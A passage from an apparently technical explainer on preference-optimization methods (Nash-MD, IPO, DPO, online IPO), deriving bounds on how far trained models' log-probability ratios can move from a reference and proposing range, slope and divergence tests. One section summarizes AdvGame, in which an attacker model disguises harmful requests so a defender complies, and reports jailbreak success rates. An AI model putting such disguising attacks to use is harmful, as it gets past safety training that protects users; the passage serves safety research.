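They also form the mixture one token at a time, by averaging the two models' logits and sampling the next token from the result. This is practical but gives a different distribution from mixing over whole responses. Suppose β = 0.5 and both models start a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they agree on everything. After "No" there are two possible next words. One model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token mixture starts with "No" half the time,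 but the mixture over whole responses does so only 37.5% of the time, because the models overlap less after "No".

In the gradient method, using the token-by-token mixture changes only the opponent, and the bound at convergence does not depend on the opponent. The mixture would matter if a developer used it as the starting point for a tilt. Its log ratios contain an extra term for every token where the models' predictions differ, and over a long response these terms could add up to more than the pull toward the reference removes.

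Sampling from the mixture is also slow, since it requires running both models for every token. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison for this reason, estimating that it would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues used this gradient method to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Every model started from the reference, a T5X-L language model that they had fine-tuned on example summaries. They trained each one for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008 and varied β, the weight of the reference in the opponent, from model to model. They used PaLM 2 to compare these models with one another and with the reward-trained model mentioned earlier, computing each win rate from 2,000 samples.

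| Weight β of the reference in the opponent | Win rate over the reference | Win rate over the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 0.983 | 0.489 |
| 0.125 | 0.982 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.989 | 0.519 |
| 0.375 | 0.987 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.501 |
| 0.625 | 0.982 | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 0.965 | 0.284 |
| 1 (best response to the reference) | 0.943 | 0.148 |

The win rate over the reference hardly separates the better models. The reward-trained model had the highest, at 0.990, yet it lost about 60% of comparisons to Nash-MD with β = 0.125, which also beat all the other models. Mixing some of the reference policy into the opponent seems to help and mixing in too much clearly hurts, but the differences across β values from 0.125 to 0.375 are small and do not follow a smooth trend.

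Munos and colleagues did not report log ratios or KL divergences, so their experiment does not show whether the models stayed within the bound of 125 nats. One set of their results, from the preference model used in training, is labeled "regularized preference", which would mean that it includes the KL penalty. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 scores 0.986 against the reference in this set. But with an antisymmetric preference model, no policy can have a regularized payoff above 1 − τ log(1/τ) against the reference, which is 0.961 at τ = 0.008. Twelve of the thirteen trained models exceed this limit, so the numbers are probably plain win rates.

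The win rates imply a minimum KL divergence from the reference. Beating the reference with a probability w close to 1 requires at least about log(1/(1 − w)) − 1 nats, which is reached by tilting the reference policy toward higher-ranked responses in a continuous ranking. For w = 0.982 this is about 3 nats. The best model's average log ratio was therefore at least about 3 nats, but the log ratio of a rare response could have been far larger.

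## Training on a fixed set of comparisons with IPO

Self-play requires someone or something to judge new responses throughout training. Developers who have only a fixed set of past comparisons can use IPO, which replaces the changing opponent with a fixed one. The limit of 1/τ still holds for the exact solution, and the limit on increases can be half that. But this solution assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, and real datasets cover very few of them.

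### The objective and the squared loss

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO. They assume that a single policy, π_data, wrote all the responses in the dataset. IPO then looks for the policy π that maximizes

P(π ≻ π_data) − τ KL(π, π_ref).

This is the best-reply problem with π_data as the opponent, so the solution is again the exponential tilt of the reference, with p(y) = P(y ≻ π_data).

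Nobody can compute p(y) for every possible response, so IPO learns the tilt from individual comparisons. Let h(y, y') be the log ratio of y minus the log ratio of y'. The normalizer cancels in this difference, and at the optimum

h(y, y') = (p(y) − p(y'))/τ.

IPO uses each comparison twice. With the winner listed first, the target for h is 1/τ. With the loser listed first, the target is 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant, twice

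(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ))².

Training therefore tries to place the winner's log ratio exactly 1/(2τ) above the loser's, which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1.

Each comparison sets a target of the same size whether the preference is narrow or lopsided, but the average over repeated comparisons depends on how lopsided it is. If 70% of people prefer y to y', then 70% of their comparisons set a target of 5 nats for h(y, y') and 30% set a target of −5, for an average of 2. Usually h can't match the averages for all pairs at once, because it has to be a difference between two numbers, one for each response. The least-squares fit gives each response the average of its targets against all opponents, which is (p(y) − 1/2)/τ, as the tilt requires.

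The averaging works only if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique if π_data and the reference can produce exactly the same responses.

### Why DPO has no such bound

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Its loss for each comparison is

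−log σ(τ h(winner, loser)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with τ times the log ratio in place of the score. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so a response that always wins has no finite target. If A beats B with probability q and there are no other responses, DPO shifts the log odds of A by log(q/(1 − q))/τ, while IPO shifts them by (q − 1/2)/τ. At τ = 0.1 the shifts are:

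| Probability that A beats B | Shift under IPO (nats) | Shift under DPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | infinite |

Comparing DPO and IPO at the same τ exaggerates the difference between them. Near q = 1/2, the log odds of q grow four times as fast as q, so DPO at τ = 0.4 has about the same effect on close contests as IPO at τ = 0.1. But DPO at τ = 0.4 still shifts the policy's log odds by 11.5 nats at q = 0.99, and at q = 1 the shift is infinite for every τ.

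Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO and DPO from one objective, which maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) minus a KL penalty with weight τ. In IPO, Ψ is the identity function, so its values lie between 0 and 1 and log ratios cannot exceed 1/τ. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log odds, which are unbounded.

Preferences often look certain in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen people all prefer it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority choice. More raters would correct the estimate when a preference only looks certain, but would not help DPO when everyone really does prefer the same response.

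Training a separate reward model can hide this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice don't reach the infinite scores implied when one response is always preferred to another, and that this underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early.

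Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on small problems without a language model. In the first, the policy chose among three responses, and the dataset contained one comparison for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO ended up always choosing A, whatever τ was, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. The IPO loss has an exact solution here, in which the log ratio for A is 1/(3τ) above that for B, which is 1/(3τ) above that for C. With a uniform reference, this gives A a probability of 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

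In the second experiment, one response never won. DPO pushed its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as τ decreased. The dataset listed for this experiment is probably a misprint, because it contains both A over B and B over A, which cancel out and would leave the policy unchanged under either method.

The last experiment used four responses. The fourth beat each of the others with probability 0.75, while the first beat the second with probability 0.99 but usually lost to the third and fourth. At τ = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first. This difference more likely came from the sample or from incomplete training than from the 0.99 probability, to which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice. If every pair appears equally often, fitted Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of the average win probabilities, so the exact minimum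 of the DPO loss also favors the fourth response. The contrast between IPO and DPO in the first two experiments, however, follows from the losses themselves.

### The bound when the reference is the opponent

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines IPO with the reference policy as the opponent, so it describes the case in which a developer samples both responses from that policy before asking people to compare them.

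Any policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the average of p(y) over the reference is 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is then at least 1/(2τ), and

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ≤ (p(y) − 1/2)/τ ≤ 1/(2τ).

On the lower side, a response that never wins has a log ratio of −log Z. As in the game, the continuous ranking spreads win probabilities as widely as possible, but here it makes Z as large as possible. The lower limit is therefore

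−log(τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)) ≈ −1/τ + log(1/τ).

These limits mirror those of the equilibrium, because the win probabilities average 1/2 over the reference instead of the trained policy. The table compares the two solutions at τ = 0.1. Its last three rows describe the continuous ranking.

| | Best reply to the reference | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible log ratio (nats) | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Lowest possible log ratio (nats) | −7.7 | −5.0 |
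| Increase for the top response | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Win rate over the reference | 90% | 90% |

In the continuous ranking, IPO multiplies the probability of a response that beats a fraction u of the reference's output by exp(u/τ)/(τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)). It therefore reaches the same win rate against the reference as the equilibrium policy with only half the KL divergence. It does worse against better opponents, since the equilibrium policy would beat it in 71% of comparisons.

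At a given τ, the fixed opponent is the safer choice for a developer worried about rare dangerous behavior. A behavior with a reference probability of one in a million can become at most 148 times as common with the fixed opponent, compared with 2,200 times at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is safer if the concern is losing refusals.

The halved upper limit depends on where the data came from. If a stronger model generated the responses and the reference policy's responses are preferred to them only 10% of the time, log Z may be as low as 0.1/τ, and the upper limit rises to 0.9/τ. At τ = 0.1, the limit is 9 nats instead of 5.

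### Missing comparisons

The exact solution can violate the bound when the dataset leaves out some pairs. Suppose ten responses have a strict ranking, and people compare each response only with its neighbors in that ranking. The IPO loss reaches zero when each log ratio is 1/(2τ) above the next, so the top and bottom responses end up

9/(2τ)

apart. At τ = 0.1 this is 45 nats, although the original objective allows a difference of at most 10 between any two responses. A chain of four responses is already enough to exceed the limit.

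If people compare all 45 pairs, the targets conflict, because the top response would have to be 5 nats above every other response while the second would also have to be 5 nats above the third. Least squares puts the top and bottom responses only 9 nats apart. The chain's larger gap comes from which pairs were compared, so longer training or a better optimizer cannot remove it. A developer who skips the easy comparisons to save on labeling costs could create such a chain by accident.

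Many datasets contain only one pair for each prompt, so they have no chains. But the target for a single comparison is still 5 nats, even if only 51% of people agree with it. If those were the only two responses, the exact solution would move their log odds by just 0.1 nats. A network that generalizes across similar prompts may average out these errors, but one that memorizes its training data will reproduce them.

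How often each pair appears can also change which response IPO favors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests IPO on three pairs of responses, first with ten comparisons of each pair and then with five, five and fifty. With equal counts, IPO gave the second response the highest probability, 0.37. With unequal counts, it gave 0.37 to the first response and ranked the responses incorrectly. The policy in this test had a single adjustable parameter, so it could not fit the pairs separately. A language model is far more flexible, but it uses the same weights for every prompt, which can create similar conflicts between prompts.

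### Responses that nobody compared

The loss contains only the difference between two log ratios, so it stays the same if training multiplies the probabilities of the winner and the loser by the same factor. It also doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability goes. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) used this invariance to argue that neither DPO nor IPO really enforces the KL penalty.

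For example, suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each, and the dataset contains one comparison, which A won. At τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero whenever A is 148 times as likely as B. One such policy gives A 0.596 and B 0.004, and leaves everything else unchanged. Another gives A 0.00148 and B 0.00001, and puts the remaining 99.85% on a response with reference probability one in a billion. That response's log-probability rises by 20.7 nats, about twice the bound, but the loss is still zero because it depends only on the probabilities of A and B.

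Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they show that infinitely many policies minimize the loss when there are three equally likely responses and the data cover only two of them. Their main text states that IPO always regularizes its solution toward the reference, but this is true only of the gap between two compared responses, not of their overall level. Jiang and colleagues add that datasets for language models almost never contain enough comparisons to determine this level.

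The optimization method can still keep the policy near the reference. If the policy stores a separate logit for each response and training starts at the reference, each gradient step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount. In the example with A and B, training stops when the winner's logit has risen by 2.5 nats and the loser's has fallen by 2.5 nats, and the other logits never change. Every log ratio then stays well within the bound. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, because a step that changes the probabilities of A and B also changes those of responses outside the dataset.

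Later experiments suggest that poor coverage matters in practice. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a test in which the data came from a strong policy, trained online for 4,000 steps. In theory, offline IPO should find a policy better than the one that generated the data, but performance hardly rose as the trained policy moved away from the reference. The paper's explanation is that the dataset effectively covers only a small part of the space of responses. This is indirect evidence for Jiang and colleagues' argument, since poor performance does not show which responses gained probability.

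Jiang and colleagues propose to fix the level by also training the policy to assign high probability to examples from the reference model's own training data. If these examples are typical of the reference, this amounts to a penalty on KL(π_ref, π), the reversed divergence. The penalty prevents common responses from disappearing but puts no useful limit on how much a rare response can gain, as the earlier example of an unbeatable rare response showed. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different loss for language models, which combines a relative term with an absolute term for each response and can help anchor the probabilities. Neither method restores the limit of 1/τ.

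### Sums and averages over tokens

A shift of 5 nats is small compared with the effect of length. If tokens have an average log probability of −1, a 250-token response starts 50 nats below a 200-token one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the losing response more likely than the winning one whenever the reference favored the loser by more than 1/(2τ) nats.

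Some developers therefore divide the log probability of each response by its number of tokens. In 2024, the IPO option in TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, averaged log probabilities over tokens, while its DPO option summed them. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) lists DPO without length normalization, whereas the *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a length-normalized version. Because the meaning of τ depends on this choice, a developer has to check the code that computes the loss.

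As calculated earlier, averaging the log ratio over 200 tokens raises the bound at τ = 0.1 from 10 nats to 2,000. The target difference between the winner's and the loser's log ratios also rises 200-fold, from 5 nats in total to 5 nats per token, or 1,000 in total. Setting τ to 20 would restore the original target at this length, but responses of other lengths would need different values.

Raising the winner's log probability can account for only a small part of this difference. If the reference gives the winner's tokens an average log probability of −1, the winner can gain at most 1 nat per token, because its probability cannot exceed 1. To reach zero loss, training has to lower the loser by at least 4 nats per token, or 800 nats in total. In practice the optimizer will probably stop earlier, but the loss is no longer minimized near 10 nats.

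Averaging also breaks the derivation when the responses differ in length. The normalizer canceled because log Z appeared once in each log ratio. After division by the lengths |y| and |y'|, what remains is

−(1/|y| − 1/|y'|) log Z.

The loss does not include this term, so its minimum is generally not the solution of the KL-regularized objective, even with unlimited data. The average may still be a useful training signal, but the proof of the bound no longer applies.

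### Online IPO and self-play

IPO becomes a form of self-play when the current policy generates the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this online IPO. At each step, the method samples two responses from the policy, has a preference model compare them, and applies the squared loss to the pair. It treats the sampled responses as fixed data when computing the gradient. If training converges, the policy is the best reply to the policy that generated the data, which is itself. Only the equilibrium π* has this property.

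Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as that of ordinary self-play. For a pair of responses, the expected loss is

h² − (2P(y ≻ y') − 1)h/τ

plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to h is −2/τ times

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τh.

Averaging over y' replaces the preference with p(y) and h with the log ratio of y minus a constant. The constant has no effect on the average gradient. The remaining expression is the bracketed term in the self-play update of Munos and colleagues, which rewards a response for winning and penalizes it for its log ratio. Online IPO uses both responses in a pair to update the policy, which can make the gradient less noisy, but the average gradient points in the same direction.

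Switching from data written by the reference policy to online data therefore changes the limits for τ = 0.1 from −7.7 and 5 nats to −5 and 7.7 nats. Online data also improves coverage, because if training shifts probability to a response outside the original dataset, that response begins to appear in new comparisons and the loss can correct its probability. Responses that remain rare still seldom appear in the comparisons.

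DPO does not become equivalent to the game in the same way. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if each response wins half the time. Otherwise, DPO's target is still the log odds of the preference, which have no upper limit.

Calandriello and colleagues also study IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the same geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference that Nash-MD uses. With a fixed weight β on the reference, training again ends at a best reply to the mixture, but they prove that the mixture itself is the equilibrium of a game with regularization strength τ/(1 − β). For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.125, that strength is about 0.114, so the bound is 8.75 nats for the mixture and 10 nats for the trained policy.

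The summarization experiments used news articles, a 770-million-parameter policy, and PaLM 2 as the final judge. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, Nash-MD in 62.1%, and a reward-trained model in 79.1%, and was statistically tied with IPO-MD. Online methods did much better than offline ones, but the setting favored them because the starting model could already write good summaries.

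The reported regularization strengths are hard to reconcile with the theory. The best τ was 1.0 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD, even though both methods are supposed to solve closely related games. At τ = 1, no response can be more than 1.72 times as likely under the equilibrium policy as under the reference. The equilibrium policy can therefore win at most 1.72 times as often as the reference against any given opponent, whichever judge compares them. It could win 79% of comparisons with the reward-trained model only if the reference already won at least 46%.

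In the earlier experiment by Munos and colleagues, the reference won about 1% of comparisons with a reward-trained model chosen by a similar procedure. If the figure is similar here, online IPO must have moved the average log ratio by at least 3.1 nats. The equilibrium at τ = 1 allows a shift of at most 0.5 nats, even for a network of limited flexibility. Training may have ended far from the equilibrium, or the code may have scaled τ differently, for example by averaging over tokens. Either way, setting τ = 1 is not evidence that log ratios stayed within 1 nat.

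### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies these losses to safety training. Its method, AdvGame, trains two language models at the same time, an attacker that rewrites prompts and a defender that responds to them. The attacker is trained to make harmful requests look harmless so that the defender complies with them, and to make harmless requests look harmful so that the defender deflects them. A third model compares pairs of responses.

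Paulus and colleagues argue that IPO resists overoptimization better than DPO because preferences are bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no limit and can outweigh the KL penalty. For example, in training the attacker, a rewritten prompt that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies an infinite difference in reward. Under IPO, it implies only a preference probability of 1. With their regularization strength β set to 0.1, the two prompts' log-probability ratios to the reference policy differ by at most 10 nats in the exact solution.

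This argument is correct for the exact objectives, and it holds for the attacker and the defender separately, whatever the other does. The paper's experiments do not show that it matters in practice. Both versions drew training responses from a running average of recent models and performed about equally well. The table gives results for two defenders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. PAIR and GCG are attacks that adapt to the model they target.

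| Test | Original model | DPO version | IPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: successful HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen: successful PAIR attacks | 45.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama: successful HarmBench attacks | 25.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama: successful GCG attacks | 42.8% | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| Llama: compliance with harmless jailbreak-style prompts | 98.8% | 69.9% | 78.8% |

The IPO version of Llama complied with more harmless requests than the DPO version but was more vulnerable to some attacks, so neither loss was better overall. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps with a small learning rate, so neither version may have come close to the point where the losses differ most, and DPO's unlimited target may have mattered little.

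The bound in these experiments is also uncertain. Paulus and colleagues did not average over tokens, which avoids one source of error. But the IPO losses they give for AdvGame multiply h by β while keeping the target at 1/(2β), unlike the standard loss earlier in the same paper. At β = 0.1, this makes the target for h 50 nats instead of 5. If the training code uses the losses as printed, the effective τ is 0.01 and the bound is 100 nats instead of 10.

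## Checking a trained model against the bound

The value of τ given in a paper or configuration file may differ from the value in effect during training, as the printed losses of AdvGame illustrate. A developer can check by measuring log ratios directly, which requires the trained model, the reference model and the judge that supplied preferences during training.

### Taking the measurements

The check uses several responses from the trained model and several from the reference for each of a few hundred prompts. The trained model's samples are needed to find large gains in probability and the reference's to find large losses, because each model rarely produces the responses that the other strongly favors. For example, responses with a log ratio above L nats make up at most e^(−L) of the reference's output, so at L = 10 they appear on average at most once in 22,000 reference samples.

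Averaging the log-probability ratio over samples estimates the policy's own KL divergence from the reference only if the samples are drawn at temperature 1 and without top-p truncation, which discards unlikely tokens. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) uses these settings to make the probabilities from generation and scoring comparable. Developers often use other settings. For example, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 during training.

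The next step is to compute the log probability of every token in the response under both models, including the token that ends it. The log-probability ratio is the trained model's total minus the reference's. Both models need the same prompt in the same format.

One can estimate a response's win probability by having the training judge compare it with fresh responses from the trained model and averaging the results. The two responses should be presented to the judge as they were in training. If training averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders, the estimate should too.

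A model trained against a mixture of itself and the reference is a best reply to that mixture, so the check should compare its responses with samples from the mixture instead. The lower limit for this model is −1/τ rather than −1/(2τ).

### The range test

At equilibrium, every log ratio lies between −1/(2τ) and 1/τ, or between −5 and 10 nats when τ = 0.1. Suppose a response has log probability −182.9 under the reference and −180.3 under the trained model. Its log ratio is 2.6 nats, which is within the bounds. If the trained model gave it −170.9 instead, the log ratio would be 12 nats, which is above the upper bound.

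### The slope test

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the equilibrium condition for pairs of responses to the same prompt. The difference in their log ratios equals the difference in their win probabilities divided by τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the response above, with a log ratio of 2.6 nats, wins 68% of its comparisons, while another response to the same prompt has a log ratio of −0.5 nats and wins 37%. The log ratios differ by 3.1 nats, which equals 0.31/0.1, so the pair satisfies the condition.

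With many responses, the developer can regress log ratios on win probabilities, using a separate intercept for each prompt because the normalizer differs between prompts. The slope should be 1/τ, or 10 in this example. This is the most informative of the three tests because it estimates the τ that training actually used. It also works for responses from any source, including ones a person wrote for the test.

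Noise in the win probabilities flattens the slope when log ratios are regressed on them. In the continuous ranking, estimating each win probability from ten yes-or-no verdicts would give a slope of about 8.3 instead of 10, and a hundred verdicts would give 9.8. Regressing win probabilities on log ratios avoids this problem because the log ratios are nearly exact, and that slope should be τ. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation. If it stays well below 1 with many verdicts per response, something other than win probability also affected the log ratios.

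Small values of τ require far more comparisons. At τ = 0.008 the slope is 125, so an error of five percentage points in a win probability becomes an error of 6.25 nats.

### The divergence test

The average log ratio over the trained model's responses estimates KL(π, π_ref). At equilibrium, it can be at most

(win rate over the reference − 1/2)/τ.

The limit is 1.5 nats at τ = 0.1 and a win rate of 65%, and about 56 nats at τ = 0.008 and a win rate of 95%. The win rate must be measured with the training judge on the same prompts.

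Responses sampled from the reference policy allow a stricter check. The negative of their average log ratio estimates KL(π_ref, π). At an unrestricted equilibrium, KL(π, π_ref) and KL(π_ref, π) add up to exactly the limit. In the 65% example, if KL(π, π_ref) is 0.8 nats, KL(π_ref, π) should be 0.7 nats.

Both sides of the comparison contain sampling error. In the continuous ranking at τ = 0.1, log ratios have a standard deviation of 2.9 nats across responses sampled from the equilibrium, so the average of 1,000 independent responses has a standard error of 0.09 nats. At τ = 0.008, the same average has a standard error of 1.1 nats. A 95% win rate measured from 2,000 comparisons has a standard error of half a percentage point, which gives the limit a standard error of 0.6 nats at τ = 0.008.

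*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways of estimating the divergence. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and measured a divergence of 6.76 nats from the starting model over 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. In small samples, a plain average can be negative, although the true divergence cannot.

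The improved estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11 nats. It computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds these up. The estimate is never negative and requires no extra passes through the models. It doesn't give the log ratio for a single response, so it helps only with the divergence test.

A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log ratio, which makes every term non-negative. In the same experiment, it averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. A few responses that were common under the reference policy and very rare under the trained model produced very large terms. At equilibrium, π_ref(y)/π(y) is at most 148 for τ = 0.1 but can reach about 10^27 for τ = 0.008, so this estimator is a poor choice when τ is small.

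### Numerical precision

Generation software and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, the order of additions and numerical precision. If one log probability comes from the generation software and the other from the training software, part of their difference is numerical error.

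This error is small on average but grows with response length. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token for vLLM, a common generation engine, in the 16-bit format BF16. This adds up to 0.16 nats over 200 tokens and 1.6 nats over 2,000. The largest possible KL divergence at τ = 0.1 is 2.7 nats, so the error matters for long responses.

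The mismatch can be much larger on single tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds probability differences as large as 1.0, which means that one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. One such token could make a response fail the range test. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switching from BF16 to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, reduced the mismatch by a factor of about 24.

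It is safest to score both models with the same software and number format. The scorer should receive the original token IDs instead of decoded text, since converting text back into tokens can change the sequence, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. As a control, the developer can then replace the trained model's weights with the reference's and score again. Every log ratio should now be zero, so any nonzero value is numerical error.

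### What a failure means

A model may break the bound because it has not reached the equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, an exact training run that starts at the reference can pass through a log ratio of −7 nats, which is below the equilibrium's lower limit, but it cannot reach −12. In the summarization experiments of Calandriello and colleagues, runs with stronger regularization took longer to reach their best performance, so a fixed number of steps may be too few when τ is large. Calandriello and colleagues also chose checkpoints by win rate, and the checkpoint with the highest win rate is not necessarily the closest to equilibrium.

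When a network cannot represent every policy, its shared weights can push the log ratio of a rare response beyond 1/τ. In an earlier example, the log ratio was 17.7 nats. Such a model fails the range and slope tests but can still pass the divergence test. If it fails the divergence test too, and the judge and τ are correct, it is not at an equilibrium even among the policies the network can represent.

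**An inconsistent judge.** If the judge's verdict depends on the order of the responses, the halved lower limit may not hold, and win rates are hard to interpret. When Tiapkin and colleagues evaluated Nash Prox, about 40% of comparisons gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders, and they excluded these from the win rates. If 40% of the comparisons with the reference conflicted and each counted as half a win, the reported win rate of 94.3% would fall to about 77%. At their τ of 0.001, the KL limit would fall from 443 to 266 nats. Neither limit is right for the test, because the evaluation used a different judge from training.

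If the training code averaged log ratios over tokens, with 200-token responses and τ = 0.1, the slope will be near 2,000 instead of 10. Dividing each log ratio by the response's length should bring the slope back to about 10. The same check could explain why online IPO at τ = 1 appeared to move the policy too far for the stated penalty. In that case, a slope near 1 would confirm the stated τ, while a slope near the typical number of tokens per response would point to averaging.

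### What a pass leaves open

Sampling cannot find the largest log ratio among all possible responses. Suppose training raises one response's probability from 10^−12 to 10^−6. Its log ratio is 13.8 nats, above the limit for τ = 0.1, but 10,000 samples from the trained model have only a 1% chance of including it. If none of those samples exceeds the limit, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the model's responses to those prompts exceed it, but the test puts no upper bound on the log ratios of those responses.

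Specific texts are easier to check. If a developer can write down a dangerous response, a single pass through each model gives the response's log-probability, however unlikely either model is to produce it. This check covers only that exact wording, not every response of the same kind.

Passing the range test also means little when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the upper limit is 125 nats, and almost any model would pass, including one unaffected by the judge's preferences. The slope test is better at detecting such a model if there are enough comparisons to estimate the win probabilities well.

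### Published measurements

Few papers report log ratios or KL divergences from preference-game training. The main results of the 2025 and 2026 papers below are win rates, some against the reference policy and others on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method and source | Model | τ | Upper limit on the log ratio (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 0.001 | 1,000 | 94.3% against the reference |
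| Online IPO, Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 0.01 | 100 | 93.6% against the reference |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0025 | 400 | 53.7% on AlpacaEval, from 34.8% before training |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.000625 | 1,600 | 30.2% on AlpacaEval, from 34.8% before training |
| DENPO, Nan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.000625 | 1,600 | 58.3% on AlpacaEval, from 34.8% before training |

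INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) is a self-play method that fits each update with a squared loss on pairs of responses. DENPO adds a term to stabilize the updates and also seeks out informative opponents.

A win rate only loosely constrains how far a trained model is from the reference policy. If conflicting verdicts count as half a win, the result for Nash Prox implies an average log ratio of at least about 0.5 nats. The divergence test would allow up to 266 nats, and even that limit assumes that training converged and that the training judge would have given the same win rate.

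INPO at τ = 0.000625 shows how weak the range test can be. The trained model scored below the original on all four benchmark measures. But training responses had at most 512 tokens, so if the reference gave the tokens an average log probability of −1, no response's log probability could rise by more than 512 nats, well below the upper limit of 1,600.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to reporting what the divergence test needs. Their best model, based on Gemma-2-2B, beat the reference in 77.4% of comparisons, as scored by the judge used in training. Adding the average log ratio would take only one more scoring pass over the same responses.

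### Convergence proofs that assume a bound

Some convergence proofs assume a bound on log ratios instead of deriving one. In Assumption B.5 of their June 2026 paper, Nan and colleagues require that

|log(π(y)/π'(y))| ≤ V/τ

for every response y and every pair of policies π and π' in the class that the learner can choose from, where V is a constant. This is a stronger requirement than the equilibrium bound, which concerns only one policy and the reference.

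The assumption holds with V = 5/4 in a three-response game built to show that INPO can need exponentially many samples. The policy class for this game contains only the reference, a sequence of exact updates from it, and the equilibrium. For a class of this kind, V = 2 is enough in any game, because exact updates keep the spread of log ratios to the reference within 1/τ. The log ratios between two such policies therefore have a spread of at most 2/τ.

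A neural network has no such guarantee. Some settings of its weights make a given response almost impossible, so no finite V covers all the policies it can represent. At τ = 0.1, increasing V from 2 to 10 raises a factor in the regret bound of Nan and colleagues from 2.6 to 57. The range test can show when an assumed V is too small. For example, a single log ratio of 25 nats at τ = 0.1 means that V must be at least 2.5.

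Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to the original analysis of INPO, which assumes that no policy moves far from the reference during training. They note that nobody has verified this assumption and that verifying it would not be straightforward. The spread argument proves the assumption for exact updates but not for neural networks, where the objection still applies.

Tiapkin and colleagues derive a bound for their proximal-point method instead of assuming one. If every game in the series has a squared error of at most ε, the spread of the log ratios to the reference is at most (1 + 2√ε)/τ. With τ = 0.1, this is 12 nats for ε = 0.01, compared with 10 for no error. With many prompts, the bound applies to the root-mean-square spread across them, so the spread on an individual prompt can be larger.

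## Judging what the bound prevents

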